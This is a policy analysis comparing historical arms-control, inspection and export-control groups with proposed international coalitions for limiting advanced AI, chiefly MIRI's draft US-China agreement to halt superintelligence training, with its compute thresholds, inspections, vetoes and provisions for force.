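Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have let an outside body count its missiles, so they negotiated limits with each other. The Soviet Union long refused to admit inspectors, and Belfield notes that the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and intelligence, which needed no cooperation from the other side.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 introduced inspections and banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Over 13 years, the United States carried out 851 inspections at 133 sites, and the Soviet Union and later Russia carried out 540 at 31 American sites, according to the Acronym Institute. The inspections ended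 on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty, the main penalty available to it.

The New START treaty, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each government declared its numbers twice a year. According to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), when inspectors came to a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted. If a state had given a false number for one missile in ten, a single random check would have a 10 per cent chance of finding a false number, but the ten such inspections allowed each year would together have a 65 per cent chance.

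New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year. START I had allowed 28, but each New START inspection covered more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. By early 2021 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. The pandemic had stopped inspections in spring 2020, after about nine years. The limit for both countries together over nine full years was 324, so both seem to have used nearly every visit they were allowed.

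Inspections never resumed. Russia refused them in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and in February 2023 announced that it was suspending the treaty. It said it would still keep to the limits but stopped sending data, and the United States withheld its own in response. The State Department was confident that Russia had not greatly exceeded the limits in 2024, but thought it might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. A few extra warheads make little difference when each side has about 1,500, but a single hidden training run could be a serious violation of an AI agreement.

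New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year (without verification, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*), but Washington had not formally replied. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that President Trump wanted a better treaty, and that his officials wanted to deal with Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage" and said that the two larger nuclear powers should make cuts first. A treaty between two leading countries can therefore lose its appeal when a third starts to catch up, and this could happen faster in AI than it did with missiles.

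New START set the same limits for both sides, which would be hard to do for AI. According to the UN scientific panel, the United States has five times as much computing power in the largest AI clusters as China, so it would have to switch off four-fifths of that computing power to match China. But unequal cuts are possible. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

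Argentina and Brazil both had enrichment plants outside full international safeguards, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory. In 1991 they set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). They had prepared for it with a series of presidential declarations, starting in 1985. They began mutual inspections before signing the agreement, according to a participant's account in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*.

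Argentina and Brazil use inspectors from each country to check the other's nuclear sites. In 2009 Brazilians made 58 visits and Argentines made 60, according to Valente (2010), in *ARGENTINA-BRAZIL*. ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency, reports 119 inspections at 75 facilities in 2025, when it had 98 inspectors available. The inspectors are not permanent staff, which helps keep the agency small.

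If inspectors find a discrepancy they cannot resolve, the agency's secretariat takes it to a commission of both countries. The commission informs the government concerned, which must correct the problem. The agency cannot impose penalties itself, and outsiders might worry that two friendly neighbours would overlook each other's violations. To guard against this, the IAEA also inspects and reaches its own conclusions under a four-way agreement in force since 1994 (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021, *30 years of ABACC*).

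Brazil and Argentina were an easier case than the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* (2016) points out that their rivalry never grew into an arms race and that they had cooperated on nuclear matters for decades. Both had recently returned to civilian rule. Starting with small visits before negotiating a treaty, as they did, might still work for data centres, because a government can stop a trial visit more easily than it can leave a treaty.

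### Suppliers who withhold

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty did not forbid the test. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year. The group had grown by 1978, when it published common export guidelines. Now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), it has 48 members and decides by consensus. Its guidelines are not legally binding, so each government applies them through its own export licences.

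The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was slow to close gaps in its export controls. Pakistan bought parts for its enrichment plant from European companies in the late 1970s, often choosing items that the control lists did not cover. The NSG held no full meetings between 1978 and 1991, while Iraq was buying equipment with both civilian and military uses. Members did not agree to control such equipment until 1992, when they also made comprehensive IAEA safeguards a condition of major nuclear exports.

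Research on whether withholding nuclear help works is mixed. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) finds that states which received sensitive nuclear help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, which suggests that refusing help makes a difference. R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) looks at centrifuge programmes in 20 countries and argues that even developing countries may now be able to build simple centrifuges on their own. The two findings are compatible if refusal delays determined governments and discourages less determined ones. By 2008 India's nuclear power stations were so short of uranium that they ran at about half their capacity, but India had already tested more bombs in 1998.

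The NSG's consensus rule did not prevent powerful members from making exceptions for friendly states. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main rule. The United States wanted a nuclear trade deal with India, and the members that objected eventually gave way. China has since blocked India from joining the group. It has also sold Pakistan reactors, which it says an older contract allows.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) more closely resembled today's restrictions on chips. The United States and its European allies created it in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and Japan joined later. COCOM had no founding treaty and kept its lists of controlled goods confidential. Members decided unanimously, so one government could block another's request for an exception.

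COCOM probably helped keep the Soviet Union behind in computing, but it is hard to say how much. In the 1980s, Western estimates commonly put Soviet computers five to ten years behind American ones. Chris Miller, in *Chip War* (2022), puts much of the blame on the Soviet decision to copy Western chips, which were out of date by the time Soviet factories could make the copies. The embargo made copying harder, but central planning might have kept the Soviet Union behind anyway.

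Soviet agents and trading companies also got round the controls. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sales became public in 1987, years after the machines had arrived. Experts still disagree about how much the machines helped, because the Soviet navy had already begun making its submarines quieter.

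Withholding technology also cost the suppliers money. *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a study by the American national academies, estimated that export controls cost the US economy about $9 billion in 1985. Allies that traded more with the East were often less willing to pay. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter list that COCOM members applied to China, and others followed. Michael Mastanduno's history of COCOM, *Economic Containment* (1992), finds that it worked better when controls were limited to goods of clear military value and the United States led by example. An AI coalition would probably do better to control a short list of advanced chips and the machines that make them than to ban anything useful for AI.

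### States that stop shipments

In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, then had to let it go because they had no legal grounds to seize the cargo. President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) five months later. Eleven governments agreed on its principles by September 2003, and more than 100 have since endorsed them.

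The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) has no treaty, secretariat or collective vote. Governments promise to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods where their own laws and international law allow it. They train together and share intelligence, and each decides for itself whether to act. This made the initiative quick to start but left the main legal obstacle in place, since a navy generally needs permission from the country where a foreign ship is registered to board it on the high seas.

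The United States dealt with part of this problem by signing boarding agreements with 11 countries that register many foreign-owned ships, including Panama and Liberia. Under some of these agreements, the US Navy may board a ship if the country does not answer a request within two hours. In 2011 Belize gave the Navy permission under its agreement to board a ship that Washington suspected of carrying North Korean missile parts to Myanmar. The crew refused to allow the boarding, the Navy did not use force, and the ship turned back.

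American officials often credited the PSI with the seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in October 2003, two months before Libya agreed to give up its weapons programme. Others said the operation had begun separately. In 2005 the US Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, claimed 11 successes in nine months. Governments keep most details secret, so outsiders cannot check how many shipments the initiative stopped or how many got through.

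A similar group could look for smuggled chips, which have to travel by ship, plane or lorry. It would need good intelligence, because legal and illegal shipments look much alike and often differ in who will use the chips. It could do very little about trained models, which don't need to be physically shipped.

### Replacing a blocked UN panel

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) is the most recent of these groups and the one that most directly bypassed a veto. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that reported on violations of the sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed the next month. That October, eleven states (the G7 countries, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and South Korea) set up their own team. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes it as a voluntary collective. It has a steering committee of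 its members, and neither Russia nor China can stop it from publishing.

The team published three reports in its first two years:

- In May 2025 the MSMT reported on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, including arms transfers.
- That October it reported on North Korea's cyber operations and on the IT workers it sends abroad.
- MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that North Korean labourers in at least 17 countries earned the government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025.

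All three reports deal with Russia or China in ways that the UN panel, which had members from both countries, might have struggled to agree on. The September 2026 report says that North Koreans are making military drones in Russia and that the Russian government disguises labourers as students. The team warned 35 countries before publication, giving them a chance to reply. The UN panel also had trouble getting answers. The Diplomat (2024) notes that 18 states had reported trade with North Korea that seemed to include banned goods, but only five answered the panel's questions.

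The team cannot enter Chinese or Russian workplaces, and it relies on its members' intelligence and on public sources. It estimates that there are between 35,600 and 101,280 labourers, a range so wide that it would be hard to tell whether the total had risen or fallen. Nearly all of them are in China and Russia, the two permanent members of the Security Council least likely to act on the findings.

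Governments friendly to the team use its work. In October 2026 its 11 members and the EU issued a statement that drew on its findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). These governments might have imposed the sanctions without the team's work. North Korea's labour programme has continued, and about 10,000 new workers arrived in China in the year to January 2026.

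A small group of states could do useful work on AI without anyone's permission by pooling intelligence about chip smuggling, large data centres and dangerous incidents, and publishing what it found. But it would know least about the countries that refused to cooperate.

### What the excluded states objected to

Countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group complained that a few industrial states had met in secret to restrict technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to share. Article IV of the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The suppliers answered that article III already forbids nuclear exports without safeguards, and that sellers would trade more freely if they trusted buyers. They published their guidelines and later held public seminars to explain them.

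The group also let some of the complainants join. Argentina became a member in 1994 and Brazil in 1996, a few years after they had set up ABACC. In 2011 the group agreed that, when members considered selling enrichment technology, they could for the time being accept the agreement between Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA as a substitute for the Additional Protocol. Membership gave former targets a say in the rules, but it also gave each new member the power to block decisions.

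After the Cold War, COCOM's members closed the committee in 1994 and replaced it in 1996 with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which also works by consensus but includes Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian opposition made it hard to add new technologies to the arrangement's control lists. In 2024 the United States and several partners therefore began to impose matching controls on quantum computers and chip-making equipment outside the arrangement, in effect forming another small group.

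China refused to endorse the PSI and questioned whether its interceptions were legal. The participants replied that they would act only within existing law. They also pointed to Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to have controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and calls on states to cooperate against trafficking. The Council left an explicit reference to interdiction out of the resolution because China objected.

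North Korea says the MSMT has no standing because it operates outside the UN, according to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. It also accuses the team of inventing its findings, according to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026). A state under sanctions would say this whatever the evidence, but an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also saw problems with the team's legitimacy, WorldECR's *New North Korea sanctions monitoring team faces ‘legitimacy’ challenges* (2025) reports. The MSMT replies that it is helping to carry out existing Security Council resolutions, and it has asked the Council to bring back the UN panel with its former strength and structure.

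A coalition that rationed AI chips would face similar complaints. Hatz notes that critics say both the nuclear regime and proposed clubs of advanced AI states divide the world into ranks. Belfield expects large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent limits on their access. He answers that export controls already restrict the market, and that his Secure Chips Agreement would at least give countries a way to earn access.

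### Which conditions hold for AI

These groups did best when they had few suppliers or parties to bring together, their members shared a threat, and they could check what was happening. Most also had some link to a universal treaty or a UN decision.

| Group | Few suppliers or parties | Shared threat | Means of checking | Universal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russian treaties | Two states with most of the world's warheads | Nuclear war between them | Satellites and counts at bases | Weak |
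| ABACC | Two states | Suspicion of each other's programme | Nuclear accounting | IAEA agreement |
| NSG | Seven at first, 48 now | More tests like India's | Export licences and IAEA safeguards | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| COCOM | The United States and its allies | Soviet military power | Licence reviews, with weak checks after sale | None |
| PSI | No, it needs many ports and ship registries | Weapons trafficking | Cargo searches based on intelligence | Resolution 1540 |
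| MSMT | 11 states | North Korea's weapons | Intelligence and public sources | UN sanctions |
| A group on advanced AI | Yes for the best chips, no for finished models | Only in part | Good for chips, poor for their use | None yet |

AI meets the condition on suppliers best. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, based in Taiwan, makes most of the leading AI chips, largely to designs by Nvidia and other American companies. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the fast memory these chips need. Belfield adds that a country could not rely on a stockpile of advanced chips for long because they soon go out of date, whereas uranium stays useful much longer.

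China is the main gap, because Huawei designs AI chips that SMIC, another Chinese company, makes with older equipment. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. It had not yet produced working chips, but the government was aiming for it to do so by 2028. Chip controls have slowed China but also given it a strong reason to make its own chips, so a group that relies on withholding chips may have only a few years to use that power.

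The suppliers also have to keep agreeing with each other. The United States imposed its controls on advanced chips in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands restricted some chip-making equipment the next year. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful though no longer leading chip, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. COCOM's European members faced a similar temptation to put sales ahead of controls. If the leading supplier is willing to trade away its own controls, its allies have less reason to turn down sales.

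Governments see less of a shared threat in AI than in nuclear weapons, because they agree about some kinds of misuse but not about whether advanced AI itself is too dangerous to build. The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though some had their own. States that supply AI chips could form a similar group to keep advanced AI from others while continuing to build it themselves. Such a group would be much easier to form than one whose members also accepted limits, but it would not restrict the most advanced projects.

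Counting chips would be much like counting warheads, but checking what the chips are used for is still unreliable. Supplier groups need less verification, because a government can refuse an export licence without inspecting anyone. This may be why governments adopted chip controls first.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) lasted 44 years without a universal treaty, so a group may not need one if its members only want to keep their own goods from an enemy. A treaty matters more when the group asks other states to cooperate. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could tell most buyers that they had already promised not to build a bomb, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team can point to resolutions that Russia and China voted for. An AI group would have no such promise to cite, because no universal treaty limits the development of advanced AI.

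## A coalition led by the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could agree on the first limit on advanced AI without waiting for a universal treaty. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the text of such an agreement, with 15 articles and notes on each. It would stop everyone from building superintelligence until researchers knew how to do so safely, which might take decades. The two countries would start the coalition, and others would join later.

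### Who decides

An Executive Council governs the coalition. At first its only members are the United States and China, which jointly fund the budget. The council sets policy and acts by consensus, so either government can block any decision.

Below the council, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, reviews training and proposes changes to the technical rules. Either council member can veto its decisions. The council appoints the body's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term.

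When waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General can act alone and immediately change the limits on training, the size of the chip clusters that the rules cover, or which research is forbidden. The change lapses after thirty days unless both governments on the council approve it.

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans any training run above 10^24 operations (1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and smaller runs need no report or approval. Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling, 10^23, so that governments can stop developers from substantially improving models whose weights are already public and can't be recalled.

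These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement notes that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The agreement would therefore end frontier training rather than supervise it, though people could keep using existing models.

Members would also have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared sites. A group counts as large if it exceeds the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what the chips at a site were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

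### One training run, from report to approval

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 operations, a sixth of what DeepSeek-V3 took. It could not use that much computation to improve an existing model, because the run would be five times the limit for further training. It would have to train a new model from scratch.

On 16 H100s, the most it could use outside a declared site, the run would take about a year. On 1,000 it would take just under six days. The company books time at a declared data centre, and the process goes like this:

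1. Before training starts, Canada reports the run to the technical body, with all the code, all the data and an estimate of the operations.
2. The technical body's staff examine the material under supervision. They can refuse the run if they do not get enough access.
3. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
4. Each country's inspectors approve the run in writing, ask for changes or refuse. Training starts only if both approve.
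5. During training, the technical body can request saved copies of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.
6. Afterwards the technical body may test the finished model, partly to find out whether the limits are still low enough.

The draft sets no deadline for the Chinese inspectors to answer and does not require them to give reasons. If they refuse, Canada can raise a dispute, but it would go to the Executive Council, where China would have to agree to any decision. The company could cut the run to a fiftieth of its size, which would need no approval, or ask for an exemption. The technical body may grant exemptions for medical systems and other safe uses, but China could veto those too.

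An emergency limit could also stop the run. If the Director-General lowered the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 during the inspection, the company would have to stop at once. If the United States supported the change but China did not, the lower threshold would lapse after thirty days and the company could try again.

Inspectors might also refuse runs for reasons unrelated to safety. If each country independently refused one harmless run in ten, 81 out of 100 harmless runs would go ahead. Retaliation could make the number much lower, since American inspectors would probably scrutinise Chinese runs more closely after China had refused a few American ones.

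The Canadian company would also have to disclose its work to two foreign governments. Inspectors may not take data away from the site, but Article X gives the United States and China everything the technical body receives. Article XIII, however, denies members access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators would have to settle which rule applies to saved copies of the model. Detecting cheating without exposing secrets would be hard even for the two council members, and Canada would not see their secrets in return for sharing its own.

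### Checking, disputes and force

Articles X to XII deal with members that break the rules. Under Article X, the United States and China use their own satellites and intelligence services to check on each other, much as the United States and Russia did under their missile treaties. Members promise not to interfere with this monitoring or hide anything from it. They also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

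Article X also provides for challenge inspections. The host has to open the site within 24 hours, and both the host and the accuser must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

Challenge inspections are a weak point in the draft because the Executive Council must first approve each one by consensus. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues say they took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention the inspected state has no right to refuse. Members of the Executive Council could veto the search for evidence as well as their own punishment, which permanent members of the UN Security Council can already veto. The other side would still have its own intelligence and its inspectors at declared sites, but challenge inspections matter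 most at undeclared sites.

Article XI gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand closer monitoring, order the government to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

Those deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but 10,000 hidden H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in about 28 hours, before the government had to acknowledge the complaint. Passing the limit is not a disaster in itself, since many developers had done so by 2025. The same chips would need almost four months for a run a hundred times larger, which leaves time for the procedure to work if somebody notices. According to the paper, intelligence services could probably find a cluster of that size. Finding a cluster of 1,000 chips is less certain, but it would need more than three years for the larger run.

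Article XII lets any member act on credible evidence that another state, inside or outside the coalition, is trying to build superintelligence. The member could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Except in an emergency, it must try sanctions and other pressure first. It must publicly explain what it is doing and stop when the threat is over. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

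Article XII lets any member use force without permission, so a veto cannot prevent it. This is also the most dangerous part of the draft. States outside the coalition have not agreed to refrain from retaliating. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers armed attacks, and few governments would accept that a training run is one. Scher and colleagues answer that frightened states would act anyway, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. That may be true for strikes on small states, but a strike by the United States or China on the other would mean one nuclear power bombing another.

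### What two vetoes would do

A deadlock between Washington and Beijing would have different effects on different decisions.

| Decision | Who must agree | If the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 | Inspectors from both | The run does not start |
| Emergency limit | The Director-General | The limit lapses after 30 days |
| Lasting change to a limit | Both, since either can veto it | The old limit stays |
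| Sale of chip-making machines, even between members | Both | No sale |
| Challenge inspection | Both | No inspection |
| Finding that a member broke the rules | Probably both | No finding |
| Use of force | Nobody else | The state that wants to act may do so |

A deadlocked council would leave the training ban in place and approve nothing new, which suits people who want a halt. But the limits would also become outdated as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations three years after signature could achieve what had taken 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. The draft bans much of the research behind this trend, but a ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large data centres.

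Deadlock is worst when one council member suspects the other. With inspections and findings blocked, the member with suspicions could only accept the risk, leave the treaty or use force. A member that leaves must give a year's notice and remove its large chip clusters or make them unusable. It is hard to imagine either the United States or China giving up its clusters to comply with a treaty it is leaving. The paper acknowledges this problem and mentions switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips.

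All other members would have even less say. The council may invite some of them to its discussions. Any of them may recommend amendments, which the council must consider but need not adopt, and all of them may attend a conference every three years to review the agreement. But an amendment takes effect for every member, including a country such as Canada, once the two council members agree to it. The proposal allows for a larger council and predicts that other countries would join for security, access to permitted AI and, if necessary, to avoid sanctions. Members could also buy AI chips, while other states generally could not. These are reasons to obey, but they would do little to make the coalition more legitimate.

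### Why not use an existing organisation?

In theory, the coalition could demand information, enter sites, set binding limits and punish violations, which today's international AI bodies cannot do. It could also change its rules quickly, an ability the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies never needed as much.

Scher and colleagues argue that a few decision-makers can change rules faster than many, that each leading power will insist on checking the other itself, and that no international body has ever had an intelligence service good enough to do that checking for them. They do not argue that existing organisations are unable to govern advanced AI. They treat the IAEA and the chemical weapons treaty mostly as models to copy, and they list an appeal to the UN Security Council among the steps to try before using force.

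These are good reasons for a small council and for mutual inspection, but weaker reasons for a new organisation, because states could in principle attach the technical body to the IAEA and still give Washington and Beijing their vetoes. The draft's treatment of Taiwan, which makes most of the leading AI chips but is not a member of the UN, supports this. The IAEA already inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites despite that, under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and the draft suggests copying this arrangement for AI.

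A two-member council would partly address the distrust on both sides. The United States fears that authoritarian states will steer the UN, but they could not outvote it on a council of two. China, which objects to exclusive groups that leave it out, would be a founding member. But China has also told the Security Council that a few countries should not decide how the world governs AI, and that objection applies to this plan.

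### Allies who were enemies

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement with wartime alliances to explain why rivals might accept its terms. Athens and Sparta put aside their rivalry to fight Persia. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. Allies also accept enormous costs. At its peak, the Second World War took more than 40 per cent of American output.

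MIRI prefers this comparison to one with nuclear nonproliferation. Nonproliferation aims to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, whereas the draft would deny it to everyone, including the superpowers.

The comparison works only if both governments see the same threat. MIRI imagines one government that is fairly confident superintelligence would kill everyone and another that has enough doubt to hesitate. It concedes that critics could call the threat unclear and, unlike a hostile army, not external. I think the second point is more serious, because a government that leaves an AI coalition might get the technology for itself, whereas Britain could not have acquired Germany's army by leaving the alliance.

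The list also includes only alliances that formed. In August 1939 Britain and France failed to agree an alliance with the Soviet Union, which instead made a pact with Germany and seized part of Poland. The Soviet Union changed sides only when Germany attacked it almost two years later. If AI followed the same pattern, the United States and China would join forces only after a disaster, and MIRI believes the first real disaster could leave no chance to do so.

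Wartime allies did not inspect each other much either. The United States and Britain hid the atom bomb project from their Soviet ally.

MIRI accepts that such alliances also end when the threat does. It sees an advantage in this, because allies plan for what comes next, as they did for the world economy at Bretton Woods in 1944. But a halt on superintelligence might have to last for decades, and the longest alliance on the list, between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, lasted ten years. The two sides were fighting each other again by 1941, with Japanese troops still in the country. If a halt succeeded, governments might also begin to doubt that it had prevented anything terrible.

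Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. According to the MIRI summary, political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. But waiting for such an event could make more intrusive inspections necessary. The draft mainly controls training, and Scher and colleagues warn that this would not be enough once existing models could do much of the work of AI research. Inspectors would then also have to monitor how people use models.

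### What the two governments have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by 24 September 2026 the United States and China had held their first AI dialogue under President Trump. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, and their governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the term does not mean that the two governments are discussing what MIRI fears.

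Progress since then has been modest. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments were still setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

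Bessent added that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

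Scher and colleagues outline a series of small steps towards their hypothetical agreement. The table compares some of these steps with what the two governments had announced by late November 2026.

| Step on the path | Announced so far |
|---|---|
| Joint declaration on forbidden uses of AI | A spoken understanding on military decisions |
| Promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Nothing |
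| Secure channel between officials | Agreed in September, unfinished in mid-November |
| Yearly confidential reports on powerful systems and data centres | Nothing |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Nothing |
| Joint tests of inspection methods | Nothing, though they expect to compare ways of testing models |
| Negotiated limits on training | "Joint guardrails", with no content yet |

The two governments are therefore somewhere in the first two of the path's six stages. Even so, Trump rejected global rules and promised bilateral ones within two days. This is weak evidence that Washington objects more to universal bodies than to limits as such, because unspecified guardrails commit him to nothing and he was under pressure at home over a series of technology outages.

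The incident channel may carry little information. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main federal testing agency has $15 million a year, while American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, which works out to about $250,000 a model. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides the work among several agencies and has no specialised centre for AI safety. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

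The draft is far from current US policy on chips. Under the draft, members could normally sell AI chips to each other, so the United States would have to drop most of its controls on sales to China. KJZZ reports that Trump said in November that he wanted China to get only older chips and would not mind if it got none. The Commerce Department has also tightened the rules on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. The draft would also require both council members to consent to sales of chip-making machines, so China could stop a Dutch company from supplying a factory in Arizona.

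## Coalitions without one or both of the leading powers

A coalition led by the United States and China cannot begin until both governments want it, but other groups could start sooner. Some writers want democracies to act together under American leadership and bring China in later, if at all. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries called for control of frontier AI without either leading power. China has founded its own organisation, which the United States has not joined.

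### Democracies led by the United States

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the best-known version of the American-led plan in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a group of democracies to secure their chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from adversaries. They would use their lead to gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

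In June 2026 Amodei also called for domestic controls, according to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). Independent assessors would test every model above a compute threshold, and the government could block or reverse a release if the assessors found an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three. Until then, Anthropic had argued mainly for transparency laws. Abroad, Amodei still wanted a coalition that would coordinate its rules, share chips among trusted partners and restrict its adversaries' access, and he hoped for universal participation in the longer term.

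By September he was also recommending narrow agreements that every country could support, so he does not seem to treat the coalition as the only route. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from limits on their chips. Governments outside the coalition will notice this interest, although it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Amodei would leave development to companies, while Belfield would move the largest training runs into a joint project of the US government, its allies and AI companies. The partners would agree on a pilot project, run it, and gradually increase their investment based on the results. They would then bring in the remaining frontier projects and finally negotiate agreements with adversaries.

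One of his reasons is that he expected frontier training to cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total by 2030, more than almost any company could raise. The largest American technology companies have since begun spending on that scale by themselves, so this reason is weaker than when he wrote in 2024.

His concern about security has held up better. RAND ranks protection against the theft of model weights on five levels. In 2024 no company had reached the third, at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and foreign intelligence services are harder to stop. A lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. A few heavily guarded sites would be easier to defend than many companies' data centres, though a successful theft from one of them would yield more.

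### A joint project with an American majority

*An international project to develop AGI*, by the research organisation Forethought, goes into the most detail and includes a draft treaty. Forethought defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, which Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites together.

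The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip industry depends on: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Taiwan could invest but would not be a founder. Other countries, including China, could join later as ordinary members.

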